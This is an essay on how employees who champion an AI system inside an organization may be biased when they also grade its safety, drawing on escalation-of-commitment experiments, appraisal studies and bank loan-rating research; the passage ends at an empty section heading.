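# When an Organization's AI Champions Also Grade the System's Safety

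## What is an AI champion, and how does one come to grade a system's safety?

An AI champion is a person inside an organization who promotes the adoption of an AI system, by appointment or by choice. Suppose a manager at an insurance company spends months persuading her directors to pay for an AI assistant that drafts replies to claimants, and they agree. Six months later, the compliance department sends her the assistant's risk assessment to sign because the company's register names her as the system's owner.

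The form requires a safety evaluation, which assesses what harm a system causes or could cause in order to decide whether and how people may use it. She knows the assistant better than anyone else in the building, which is a good reason to ask her, but she also has a stake in the answer. A stake is anything a person could gain or lose from the verdict: money, a career, a reputation, or her view of herself as someone who chose well.

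The champion may be honest and still misjudge the system's safety. She has staked her reputation on the assistant, she would like the credit if it succeeds, and she may be a former sceptic whom the tool won over. Much of the evidence on whether these things bias a judgement comes from outside AI, in experiments on commitment, field studies of how people report on their own projects, and comparisons of evaluators with and without a stake.

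### Independence and distance

An internal evaluation is one that the organization building or using the system does itself. An independent evaluation is one done by people with no stake in the verdict. An evaluation can be both, since the organization's own audit unit may have no stake in how the assistant is graded. An outside consultant does have a stake if they hope for a second contract.

Development agencies have worked on this problem for decades, since they too pay for projects and then have to judge them. The United Nations Evaluation Group's *Norms and Standards for Evaluation* (2016) bars people from an evaluation team if they were directly responsible for setting the policy or for designing or managing the project, or if they expect to be soon. That rule would exclude the insurance manager. The norms also require that evaluators can speak freely without risk to their careers.

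Institutional distance is how far evaluators are separated from those they evaluate in hierarchy, pay and choice of assignment. A checklist from the Evaluation Cooperation Group, a body of evaluation offices at development banks, breaks it into facts one can look up: whether the evaluation unit sits outside the programme's line management, who hires, pays and dismisses the unit's head, and whether the unit picks its own subjects. The checklist also covers evaluators' personal stakes in a programme, including having money in it, having relatives with influence over it, having made earlier decisions about it, and having applied for a job with it. These rules are for aid programmes and banks. Their description of independence is good enough to use for AI, but it doesn't prove that independent evaluators reach more accurate verdicts.

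In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, gave two practical reasons to ask insiders anyway: organizations have access to their own material, and their internal evaluations of AI were more mature than independent ones at the time. The agency still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, partly because organizations may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. In support, it quoted a comment from the engineering association IEEE about developers who certify their own software. This argument about incentives doesn't establish how much self-assessments differ from outside ones.

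### From product champion to AI champion

Donald Schon introduced the idea of the champion to management research long before AI reached the office, in a 1963 Harvard Business Review article, *Champions for Radical New Inventions*. The article was about why inventors struggled to sell truly new products to the US military, and about resistance to innovation in business. According to a later review, *Champions to enhance implementation of clinical and community-based interventions in cancer*, these "product champions" were often the inventors themselves and worked in organizations that were unwilling to support change.

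In 1990 Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins proposed a theory of who becomes a champion. Shea (2021), in *A conceptual model to guide research on the activities and effects of innovation champions*, lists the theory's elements, including risk taking, social adroitness, an inspiring leadership style, and tactics such as building coalitions and appealing to higher authority. Other researchers applied the idea to information technology. Mullins, Kozlowski and colleagues (2008), in *The Role of the Idea Champion in Innovation*, studied Internet use in the mid-1990s and found support for a model in which having a champion affected how much people used the Internet.

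Champions used to emerge on their own because they believed in a cause, but many organizations now appoint them. Shea, writing about health care, notes that commitment to the role can include risking one's reputation if the effort fails, and that leaders who appoint a champion want that person to take ownership of the idea. Yet in one study Shea discusses, the appointed champions lacked the commitment to inspire change. An appointed champion may therefore have less to lose than one who emerged independently, at least at first, though Shea found little evidence on how the two differ.

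This literature also treats the champion as a means of getting an innovation into use. *Changing hearts and minds* (Weiner, Meza and colleagues, 2024) describes how championing works in health care. Champions address inertia, indifference and resistance by winning people over to a vision and raising their confidence as a group, which leads to wider and more faithful use. The champion does not judge whether people ought to use the innovation. That is reasonable for an evidence-based treatment, because other people have already tested it. An organization that adopts an AI system often has no such evidence for its own use of the system, so somebody still has to judge whether people ought to use it.

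*An Agency Perspective on New Technology Champions* proposed treating champions as agents of the people who will use the technology. This raises the questions of whether the champion's self-interest matches the users' interests and who bears the risk.

Today's programmes differ in how far they treat championing AI as a job. *‘When everyone’s responsible, no one is’* (Dina, 2026) reports that champions at the automation company Zapier stay in their own departments but spend 30% to 40% of their time on AI, and that the company removes that share of their other duties. (Zapier paid for Dina's trip to the retreat where its staff described this.) The role includes listening to users, building things, and turning the mandate into something the team can measure. Carta, which makes equity management software, used a dashboard to find champions. It picked out the engineers who used the most tokens,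 the units of text that a model processes, and gave them chances to show colleagues what they had learned, according to LeadDev's *Your AI champions are the key to engineering adoption* (2026).

The British government uses the title more loosely, for six people who each wrote a plan to speed up AI adoption in one sector. The Cabinet Office published the plans as *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026). These champions promote AI across whole industries, so they fall outside the definition used here.

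### The Claude Code champion kit

Anthropic's *Claude Code champion kit* describes a champion's activities in detail. Anthropic, an AI laboratory, wrote the kit for engineers who already use its coding tool, Claude Code, and want their colleagues to adopt it. The suggested activities take roughly 40 to 70 minutes a week in total.

Champions post prompts, screenshots and small wins wherever the team already reads. Anthropic wants these posts to share techniques that a colleague can reuse the next day. A post about finding components without tests by pointing the tool at a folder is more useful than one about closing eight tickets in a week.

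Anthropic advises champions to respond to doubters by acknowledging the concern, reframing it briefly and proposing one demonstration on the person's own code. "Most concerns are resolved by a single successful experience," it writes. Some of the suggested replies concede much of the objection. If an engineer says she is faster without the tool, the champion grants that she is probably right about code she writes routinely and suggests trying it on the chores she avoids. If an engineer does not trust AI with production code, the champion says that no change should go in unread and demonstrates a mode in which the tool presents its planned edits before making any.

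When a colleague says "I tried it once and it hallucinated," the champion explains that this usually happens because the user gave the tool too little context, then reruns the request with the right files attached. This is sensible technical support, but the same habit would damage a safety evaluation, where the evaluator needs to record the first failure. Colleagues who have never read the kit will keep writing incomplete requests, and the organization will have to deal with the results.

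The kit has a thirty-day plan with a signal of success for each week. In week one, a few colleagues react and at least one asks a question. In week two, someone else posts an example. In week three, the same people keep coming back, and by week four, others are answering the questions. All four signals measure engagement and use. The champion also sends a lead or administrator a short summary of what is working and what is not, which provides a way to report problems.

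The kit does not give champions the job of grading safety. It directs questions about security and data handling to the administrator, with the instruction that "champions should not improvise this answer." Anthropic's design thus separates promotion from safety evaluation, and any employer that combines them does so later. By then, the champion has vouched for the tool to the whole team, under their own name, for a month or more.

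### How the two roles merge

The simplest reason champions end up grading a system's safety is that expertise is scarce. An organization that wants to know how a coding tool might go wrong needs somebody who understands it, and the people who have used it most are usually the enthusiasts. A dashboard like Carta's would identify the same people as candidates for champion and for safety grader. In a firm of a dozen people, the only candidate may be the person who chose the assistant, set it up and looks after it. Zapier's version of the champion role already includes measuring results, and could easily expand to include measuring harm.

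Some organizations deliberately give both roles to a single AI office. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on federal AI use, for instance, describes agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" and also tasks them with mitigating the risks of higher-impact systems.

In the remaining route, as in the opening example, a form goes to the system's owner. This is policy in Canada, where the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the senior official responsible for the programme that uses an automated system to complete the system's impact assessment before launch, unless the head of the department names someone else. A proposed rewording, *Text changes to the Directive*, leaves the duty with that official. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the score places the system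 on one of four levels.

From Level II upwards, the directive requires the official to consult qualified experts and publish their review or a summary of it. A Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending. But the official's own answers set the level, and therefore how much scrutiny follows. Under the instructions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, anyone who does not know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question is scored as low risk.

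A rule of this kind specifies who must sign but not whether the signatories ever advocated for the system, and many officials must have inherited their systems from a predecessor.

Champions also differ from developers. A developer builds the system and knows how it was made and tested, while a champion gets people to use it and knows the office where it will run. One person can be both, as Schon's inventors often were. At IBM, Neel Sundaresan led the building of a coding tool named Bob and then planned its rollout to the company's engineers. He told LeadDev that the engineers had meanwhile used Bob to build 40% of its own features. An AI laboratory is in the same position when its staff write code and run experiments with the model they are developing. Its safety evaluators may then be judging a product that their employer sells and that they depend on every day.

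### Three ways a verdict can go wrong

Suppose the insurance manager signs off on the assistant, but it is unsafe. She may have read the same complaints anyone else would have read and sincerely believed the risk was low. In that case, appealing to her honesty wouldn't help, because she was already honest. The remedy is to have someone else judge the assistant's safety, or to use a standard set before the evidence came in.

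She may instead have knowingly left out that the assistant gave two claimants the wrong deadline for an appeal. A second judge is little help if he sees only her file. He needs the raw records, and her staff need to be able to report such problems without suffering for it.

Or she may have used a test designed for the assistant to pass. She picked fifty routine letters, the assistant handled them all well, and she reported exactly that. She read the results correctly and hid nothing, so neither having someone else review the results nor protecting whistleblowers would expose the problem. To prevent it, somebody else has to choose the cases and the pass mark.

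This can happen without any bad intent. Sundaresan began the rollout of Bob with the teams he thought most ready for AI, which already had good testing discipline. Although that order is a sound way to introduce a tool, it would be a poor way to sample the tool's risks, because the teams most likely to let an error through come last.

The Evaluation Cooperation Group's checklist makes a similar division. It warns of relationships that might tempt evaluators to investigate less than they should, withhold some of what they learn, or soften or slant their conclusions. The match is rough, since people can slant findings on purpose as well as by mistake.

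### Why safety is easier to misjudge than usefulness

A champion sees the benefits of a system all the time. LeadDev reports that one IBM team used Bob to cut a four-week task to one day, and another cut a 30-day task to two days. The figures come from Sundaresan, who has a stake in them, but the engineers on those teams could check them against their own calendars.

Harms give much weaker feedback. A clerk notices within a day that the insurance assistant saves ten minutes on every letter. But if one letter in several thousand states a wrong deadline, a claimant may lose the right to appeal, and the clerk who sent it may never hear of it. A serious fault this rare can go unnoticed through months of smooth use. The official who fills in the Canadian questionnaire is also not normally one of the people whose rights, health or economic interests the decision could harm.

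Some harms are easier to see. When a coding tool writes a function that doesn't work, the engineer sees a test fail within minutes, and an experienced champion may be the best critic available for such faults. But code with a security hole can pass every test. The hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and the loss then falls on customers who had no part in choosing the tool.

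## Does choosing a system make people judge it more kindly?

The insurance manager chose the assistant, and six months later she has to judge it. Psychologists have studied positions like hers since the 1970s, mostly by asking students to make imaginary investments. Their results suggest that choosing something makes people stick with it, at least sometimes. But a safety evaluation depends on what the evaluator thinks of the system, and there is less evidence on whether choosing something also makes people think better of it.

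A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that nobody can recover, such as what the insurer spent to set up the assistant. That money is gone whether the company keeps the assistant or drops it, so under standard economic theory, the company should ignore it and compare only what each option will cost and bring in from now on. Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing support for a course of action after bad news about it. One proposed cause is self-justification, the wish to see one's own earlier decision as right.

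An employer choosing an evaluator needs to know which of these is the cause. If past spending sways people, it could sway a newcomer who has seen the budget as much as it sways the manager. If the cause is self-justification, the newcomer should be unaffected, since he has no earlier decision to defend.

### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw tested self-justification on 240 business students in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Each student played a financial officer at a company with falling earnings. The company had decided to put an extra $10 million of research money into either its consumer products division or its industrial products division. Some students studied the figures, picked the division themselves and wrote a short justification. Others read that a different officer had already picked one.

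The story then jumped ahead five years. Some students saw figures in which the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and the rest saw the reverse. All the students then had $20 million to split between the two divisions. Staw measured how much went to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first choice | The chosen division did well | The chosen division did badly |
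|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Another officer | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Students who had picked a division and watched it fail gave it $13.07 million, about two thirds of the research money. Students who inherited the same failure gave it $9.43 million, a little less than half. The $3.64 million difference is the evidence for self-justification. The first group's allocation alone would prove little, because a struggling division may well need more research money than a healthy one.

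Staw measured how much money students allocated to a division, and a student could have had either of two reasons for allocating a lot. He might have believed that the division was sound after all, or he might have thought it was struggling and wanted to rescue it. The difference would matter in an AI champion. A manager who reports that the assistant is giving claimants wrong deadlines, and asks for money to repair it, has escalated her commitment but has also evaluated the system honestly.

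### What happened when others repeated it

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) repeated the experiment in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, using a Polish translation of Staw's scenario. They recruited 425 people and kept 365 after excluding those who had rushed through the survey or left it open for most of an hour. Making the first choice had no detectable effect on the allocation (p = 0.83). The combination of making that choice and then hearing bad news, where Staw had found his effect, also had no detectable effect (p = 0.70).

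The Polish participants also gave the chosen division more money when it had done well, whereas Staw's students had on average given it more when it had done badly. The Polish participants may have understood the task as rewarding success, and Staw's students as sending money where it looked most needed. A scenario that people can reasonably read both ways is an unreliable measure of bias.

The sample was 50% larger than Staw's, so the failure is hard to attribute to chance. The survey had no attention checks, but bored participants would probably have split the money evenly, and only 40 people did. Unlike Staw, Białek and colleagues did not ask participants for a written justification. They had good reasons to leave it out, since Staw's hypothesis concerned responsibility and did not mention writing, and people remember better what they have had to explain. But an AI champion writes a business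 case, presents it to the directors and repeats it to her colleagues. If the writing helped to produce Staw's result, then arguing for a system may commit people to it more than choosing it does, and the Polish experiment could not have detected that.

A more recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin, 2025), found partial support for Staw's claims about responsibility. The work was preregistered, meaning that its plans were put on record in advance. That makes it harder to go looking for a favourable analysis afterwards, so even partial support deserves some weight.

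Older attempts had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986) used only the condition in which Staw had found his effect, where participants choose a division and it fails. They found no escalation. Participants either cut the division's share or split the money about evenly, depending on their personalities. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reported that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation among 257 undergraduates, but that neither was necessary. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists two attempts: the failed Polish replication and a mixed result from Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), who studied whether changing the person responsible helps.

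*Preference-Based Escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) offers an explanation that doesn't involve saving face. People who choose a division usually like it better than the other one, while many who inherit someone else's choice would have chosen differently. When the researchers compared choosers with non-choosers who had preferred the same option, the effect of responsibility largely disappeared. On this account, the insurer gains little by handing the evaluation to a colleague who had no part in the purchase but preferred the same system.

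The safest reading is that responsibility does sometimes increase escalation, but much less dependably than Staw's figures suggest.

### Persisting with a project and believing in it

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, measured persistence and belief separately. They asked college students to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The project had a $10 million budget and was 90% complete when a rival began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar but faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10% of the budget to finish its plane.

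Other students read about the same rival, but their company had not yet started building a plane. An employee proposed spending the last $1 million of the research budget on one, and only 10 of 60 students agreed. The researchers wondered whether a $1 million plane sounded shoddy, so they raised the figure to $10 million for another group, and again 10 of 60 agreed.

Another group of students read the original two stories and estimated the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. Those whose company had nearly finished the plane gave an average of 41, which still made failure more likely than success, and those whose company had not started gave 34. The difference was barely statistically significant and comes to about a third of a standard deviation. The sunk cost raised the share of people willing to spend from 17% to 85%, but it raised the average forecast by only seven points.

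Howard Garland used the same plane in *Throwing Good Money After Bad* (1990) and varied how much of the budget the company had already spent. The more it had spent, the more willing people were to continue, but their estimates of the plane's profitability did not rise. If that holds for AI, a champion might fight to keep a system running and still be able to judge how good it is.

In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel (2000) then tested whether optimism leads people to invest or the decision to invest makes them optimistic. In one experiment, they told some participants exactly how likely the project was to succeed, which left little room for wishful forecasting. The sunk cost still made these participants more willing to invest. In another experiment, people who estimated the chance of success after deciding whether to invest gave higher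 estimates than people who did so beforehand.

The order suggests that people first decide to carry on and then become more hopeful, perhaps because a hopeful forecast makes the decision look sensible. It may also help explain why Garland found no change in belief where Arkes and Blumer found a small one, since a forecast can depend on when the researcher asks for it. Suppose the insurance manager renews the assistant's licence in March and fills in its risk assessment in April. If the finding carries over to safety, she might record a lower risk than she would have in February, before the renewal.

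Arkes and Blumer doubted that people grow fond of bad investments. They noted that poor investments usually cause distress, and they attributed the effect to a wish not to appear wasteful. In another of their scenarios, the owner of a printing company can buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. When the owner had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students bought the press. When the owner had just spent the $200,000 on a different press, only 43 of 81 did, although the percentage improvement was the same. An insurer could turn down a safer assistant for the same reason, even if no one there thought highly of the current one.

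### Do you have to have made the decision yourself?

Arkes and Blumer also told the plane story in the third person, about a company called Acme Airlines, so the students were giving an opinion about somebody else's project. When the plane was nearly finished, 37 of 58 students (64%) thought Acme should complete it. When nothing had been spent, 2 of 37 (5%) thought Acme should start the project.

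The share in favour of finishing was significantly lower than among students who imagined running the company themselves, but most of the effect remained. A similar comparison, between a ski trip people had paid for and one they had won, showed no clear difference. The researchers concluded that the evidence for personal involvement was equivocal.

A sunk cost can also sway someone who never chose the project but has heard what it cost, so an evaluator from another department may not be free of the problem. Olivola (2018) called this the interpersonal sunk-cost effect. In one of his examples, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake when someone else had gone to the trouble and expense of baking it.

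Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, would explain why. In this theory, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Somebody who is already $9 million down barely feels another million but is strongly attracted by a chance to win some of the money back, so they will take a gamble that a new investor would refuse. The person only has to treat the loss as the starting point, even if they feel no guilt about the original decision. An evaluator may do this if the first page of the file sets out the programme's budget.

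### Real money and real effort

Most of these experiments involve no real stakes. One exception is Arkes and Blumer's experiment at the Ohio University Theater, which randomly assigned 60 season-ticket buyers to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

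Textbooks often cite this experiment, but its statistical evidence is weak. The overall analysis found no significant effect of price, and the difference in the first half of the season was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. If the effect is real, it faded within the year. A champion's attachment to an old purchase might also fade, unless she has to defend the purchase every quarter.

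Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the sunk-cost effect when they moved from hypothetical scenarios to behaviour. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) gave the same people both kinds of task and found the usual effect in the scenarios but the opposite when participants made actual investments. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), however, did replicate a sunk-cost effect.

Champions mostly put in effort, while their employer usually provides the money. The evidence for a sunk-cost effect is even weaker for effort than for money. Bogdanov et al. (2026) describe an earlier experiment that seemed to show the effect for mental work, and a series of direct replications that did not reproduce it. The months the manager spent learning how the assistant behaves may therefore influence her less than the story of the plane suggests.

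### Managers who rate the people they chose

Nobody in the work discussed so far graded how well something was performing. Managers do this every year when they appraise employees, and a manager appraising an employee they picked is the closest parallel to a champion grading a system.

Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman tested this with 298 students in *Performance Evaluation in a Dynamic Context* (1982). Some participants decided which employee to promote, while others learned that someone else had made the promotion. All of them then read that the promoted employee was performing badly. Those who had made the promotion rated the employee more favourably, gave larger rewards and forecast better results. Both groups read the same record, so the employee's performance cannot explain the difference. Of the experiments here, this one bears most directly on lenient safety grading because the rating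 itself was among the outcomes it measured.

*Escalation Bias in Performance Appraisals* (F. David Schoorman, 1988) examined real appraisals of 354 clerical employees at a large public-sector organization. Supervisors who had taken part in a hiring decision rated the employee higher if they had agreed with the decision and lower if they had been overruled. But Schoorman could not assign supervisors at random, and some of the higher ratings may have been deserved. A supervisor who gets the candidate she wanted may also have someone who suits her way of working, or may train that person more carefully. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the laboratory result that choosing causes the leniency, but stronger evidence that the pattern occurs outside the laboratory.

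Overruled supervisors may rate the person they opposed too harshly, as well as supervisors rating the person they wanted too generously. In *Bias in Performance Ratings*, Slaughter and Greguras (2008) tried to separate these two effects. In their experiment, with 210 participants, the ratings again depended on the rater's earlier decision. In *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Angelovski, Brandts and Solà (2016) had managers rate employees they had hired, employees they had declined to hire but received anyway, and employees the experimenters had assigned. In all three versions of the experiment, managers favored the people they had hired or were biased against the people they had turned down.

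This evidence suggests that if an insurer responded to the champion's stake by giving the safety evaluation to the loudest opponent of the purchase, it would replace a lenient grader with a harsh one. Like the champion, the opponent has publicly judged the assistant, and a bad report would prove him right. Harshness may be the less harmful mistake when a wrong letter can cause a claimant to lose an appeal, but the insurer shouldn't call the result independent.

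Angelovski and colleagues also found that when employees rated each other, those whom the manager had neither hired nor rejected tended to favour the manager's hires and mark down the people the manager had turned down. These employees had no choice of their own to defend, so a champion's preference may also affect the ratings of people who work under her. That is a reason to consider evaluators' institutional distance from the champion as well as who made the purchase.

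### Bank executives and bad loans

Banks offer a test with real careers and money at stake. When a bank expects that a borrower will not repay, it has to set money aside for the loss and eventually write the loan off. That judgement may fall to the executives who were in charge when the bank made the loan, and for them, admitting that the loan is bad means admitting that the lending was poor.

Staw, Barsade and Koput followed 132 California banks over nine years in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997). Turnover among senior executives predicted larger provisions for loan losses and more write-offs. This fits the idea that new executives, who had not overseen the loans, were quicker than their predecessors to recognise how bad the loans were.

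It also fits other explanations. A bank with many bad loans is more likely to push out its executives, so the bad loans may cause the turnover. Or a board may lose patience and bring in a new chief executive to clean up the accounts, in which case the board's decision causes both the turnover and the write-offs. Following the banks over time helps a little because it shows which event came first, but a board can see trouble coming well before it shows up in the accounts.

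Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019) got around this in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* by studying government-owned banks in India, where chief executives have to leave at a fixed retirement age. The timing of these departures therefore doesn't depend on the state of the loan book or on a board's plans for a clean-up. The banks recognised more bad loans after a new chief executive arrived, which is much stronger evidence that the change of person caused the change in how the loans were judged.

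Even so, we can't tell from the retirement rule why the newcomers were stricter. A new chief executive gains by declaring losses early, because the predecessor takes the blame and every later year looks better by comparison. Accountants call this a "big bath". The incumbent may also have known exactly how bad the loans were and kept quiet to protect their reputation, which would have affected what they reported but not what they believed. Studies of loan officers who know that a colleague will soon take over their files bear on that possibility.

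The parallel with AI is fairly close. A new head of claims who inherits the insurance assistant has no reason to defend the purchase and may have a reason to find fault with it, so she would probably evaluate it less favourably than her predecessor did. The bank studies don't establish how accurate her evaluation would be, because they mostly record the losses people recognised and have no perfect measure of the actual losses.

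### When people let go, and when they are right not to

Some people respond to sunk costs in the opposite way. In *De-Escalation of Commitment in Oil Exploration* (1990), Garland, Sandefur and Rogers gave petroleum geologists a drilling problem and varied how many dry wells the venture had already paid for. As the sunk costs rose, the geologists became less willing to fund the next well and lowered their estimates of the chance of finding oil there.

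Each dry well is a sunk cost, but it also gives a trained geologist evidence about the rock. Students who faced the rival's plane, by contrast, could still hope that their own would somehow find a market. Bad news that is hard to explain away seems to protect people from escalation, and the geologists had the expertise to interpret it.

Some of an AI system's faults are as obvious as a dry well. When a coding tool produces a function that fails its tests five times running, an enthusiast has little room for interpretation. A rare wrong deadline in an insurance letter is much easier to explain away. The enthusiast can say that the clerk's request was incomplete, that the supplier has since updated the model, or that the claimant's case was unusual, and each explanation may be true. If the contrast between planes and oil wells means what it seems to, having a stake in the system should distort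 judgements about rare and ambiguous harms more than judgements about frequent and obvious ones.

Persistence can also be the right decision. Northcraft and Wolf (1984) pointed out that many laboratory traps reward patience. Someone who has waited twenty minutes for a bus has some reason to keep waiting, because the bus is more likely to come soon than it was at the start. A project that is nine tenths finished needs only the last tenth of the money to deliver the whole benefit. In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) separated the amount already spent from how close a project was to completion, and found that only closeness to completion mattered to people. That casts doubt on earlier experiments, including Garland's own, in which spending and completion rose together.

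The insurance manager may have equally good reasons to keep the assistant. The supplier may be able to fix the deadline problem in a week, and the clerks who wrote letters by hand also made mistakes. These reasons belong in the decision about whether to use the system, but they don't justify recording a lower error rate. An organization that asks her for a single verdict, safe or unsafe, encourages her to mix that decision with her assessment of the errors.

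### How large is the effect overall?

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, pooled the results of more than 160 studies. Escalation rose with the money and time already invested, with personal responsibility for the first decision, and with threats to the decision maker's ego. It also rose with the decision maker's experience and expertise. This is a concern for an organization that picks its evaluator because she knows the system best, although expertise can also reduce escalation, as it did with the geologists.

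Their results showed little relation between public evaluation of the decision and escalation, contrary to the popular assumption that people commit more firmly when others are watching. This should slightly lower one's confidence that concern for reputation drives the effect. It shouldn't do more than that, because a student in a short experiment has almost no reputation to lose, while a champion may have spent a year publicly backing a product.

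Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015) combined 98 effect sizes in *On the Sunk-Cost Effect in Economic Decision-Making*. They distinguished decisions about using something already paid for from decisions about putting more into something unfinished. An AI champion faces both. Leaving the assistant switched on because the licence runs until December resembles using theatre tickets because they are already paid for, and paying to extend it to a second department resembles spending more to finish a plane.

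These reviews make it hard to dismiss the whole subject because of one failed replication. But journals have tended to prefer positive results, which pushes the reviews' averages up. And most of the outcomes the reviews pool are sums invested or choices to continue, so the average effect could be large even if people's beliefs barely changed.

### From investments to safety ratings

None of these researchers asked anyone to rate the safety of an AI system or estimate how often a system harms people. They measured money allocated, willingness to continue, forecasts of commercial success, ratings of employees and the recognition of bad loans. The employee ratings and the loans are the most useful for judging a champion, because in both cases someone had to judge how well an earlier choice had turned out. Both suggest that people are lenient towards their own choices. The sunk-cost experiments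 give more reason to expect a champion to keep a system going than to misjudge it.

The effect may be weaker when champions judge safety. The students who promoted a poor employee had only a short written record, while a champion may have used the system every day for months and could use that knowledge to correct an overly favorable first impression. A person may also take more care over a claimant's lost appeal than over an imaginary company's profits. But the effect could also be stronger, because the champion has argued for her choice in public and for far longer than any student did, and she seldom gets clear evidence of the kind of harms described earlier.

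How a champion came to the system should matter too. Staw's results suggest that an official who inherits an automated system along with a new post would have little to justify, like his students who took over another officer's decision. A manager appointed champion after the directors signed the contract falls in between. She didn't choose the assistant, but she may later write a great deal in its favour, and nobody has established whether choosing a system or writing in its favour commits people to it more strongly.

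A modest bias could still change the outcome for the many systems that fall near a cutoff. The seven points that separated the two forecasts for the radar-proof plane would make no difference to a system that was plainly safe or plainly dangerous. In the Canadian assessment described earlier, an official who gave the system the benefit of the doubt on a handful of answers could lower its rating by a level without writing anything false.

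Researchers could measure the effect directly with a small change to the hiring experiments. They would have half the participants choose between two AI assistants and argue for their choice in writing, assign the other half an assistant, and then show everyone the same log of the assistant's errors. Each participant would estimate how many of its next thousand letters will contain a harmful mistake and separately decide whether the company should keep using it. Because the researchers would know the true error rate, they could see whether the choosers were too lenient or the other participants were too harsh.

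## Do people hold back bad news about projects that carry their name?

A champion can judge a system correctly and still give her employer a more favorable assessment than she believes. The study of Indian banks could not rule out that the retiring chief executives did this. To separate what people know from what they report, it helps to study people whose reasons for speaking up change while the facts stay the same.

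In *Information and incentives inside the firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) studied loan officers at a large multinational bank in Argentina who knew roughly when a colleague would take over their files.

### Loan officers who expected a successor

The bank's division for small and medium businesses assigned each borrower to one loan officer, who recommended how much to lend the firm and rated every month how likely it was to repay. She was therefore grading the results of her own lending, much as the insurance manager grades the assistant she argued for. The ratings ran from 1, the lowest risk, to 5. Officers used their own judgment to choose between 1, 2 and 3, but had to give a 4 or 5 to a firm in default or foreclosure.

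The bank recommended that no officer keep a borrower for more than three years, and managers often followed this, though not strictly. According to the study's 2008 working paper, which covers 100 officers and 1,248 firms, 58% of the pairings that reached 34 months ended within the next three months. The timing depended on when the officer had taken on the firm, so a handover was about as likely for a healthy borrower as for a failing one.

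To measure accuracy, the researchers looked at which firms defaulted in the following year. If an officer's ratings are informative, the firms she rates 2 should default more often than the firms she rates 1. The researchers also used a public registry at Argentina's central bank to see how other banks rated the same firms in the same months. They could then measure how much an officer's rating added to what other lenders already thought, and control for changes in the firms themselves.

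At the end of an officer's first year with a firm, firms rated 2 were about 20 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1. By the end of the second year, the two groups were equally likely to default. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, the difference was 28 points. The officers' ratings also became more lenient relative to other banks' ratings over the first two years and then stricter again, which means that the mistakes had mostly favoured the borrower.

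Learning can't explain this pattern, because an officer who gradually gets to know a firm should keep getting better at rating it. The arrival of a new officer can't explain it either. Officers who ended up keeping their borrowers showed the same pattern, so expecting a successor was enough to produce it. The bank's computer program also rated each firm, using its accounts, repayment history and collateral, and those ratings did not show the pattern.

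Nobody asked the officers what they privately believed. Some may have learned the bad news late because they looked harder at a firm's management as the handover approached. But they collected the figures for the computer rating every month throughout, so it is more plausible that they kept quiet about problems than that they failed to look for them. This is the clearest case so far of people leaving out what they knew.

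The swing was larger where the officer had increased lending to the firm the most. These officers are the study's closest equivalent to a champion. The swing did not appear among the oldest quarter of officers, those over 38, whose reputations were presumably more secure. The bank did not assign borrowers to officers at random, so both comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result.

### Why exposure costs more than confession

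The researchers had no data on the officers' pay, so they measured career success by how many firms the bank let each officer manage. Honesty hurt officers' careers even though the bank wanted accurate ratings. An officer who downgraded a firm in her third year with it went on to manage 15% fewer firms.

An officer's career suffered more when her successor downgraded the firm soon after taking over than if she had downgraded it herself. The damage was two to four times as great according to the working paper's introduction, and four to five times according to its detailed results. The successor faced no penalty for a downgrade in her first six months.

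Hertzberg and his colleagues attribute the difference to the two skills the bank looks for, lending well and spotting trouble. A bad loan suggests that the officer lacks the first skill, but if she reports it herself, she shows the second. If her successor reports it, she looks bad at both. The insurance manager is in a similar position. If she tells the directors in May that the assistant gets deadlines wrong, she has to explain a faulty system. If a new head of claims tells them in November, she also has to explain six months of clean reports.

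Officers may have waited until the third year, even though exposure was so damaging, because a troubled firm sometimes recovers. More than half of the firms rated 2 did not default within two years (44% did), so an officer who said nothing in her second year had a fair chance that the problem would disappear before anyone else saw it. That chance shrank as the handover approached, and officers downgraded firms about four times as often in the last six months before the handover period as in the six months before that.

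This candour warned the bank about bad firms, and it also let the bank rely on good ratings again, because officers were now willing to give poor ones. In the year before a handover, the bank's lending to the officers' borrowers rose relative to what the same firms borrowed elsewhere. A champion who reports a system's faults might likewise find that her directors trust her good news more.

### A simple rule for reporting bad news

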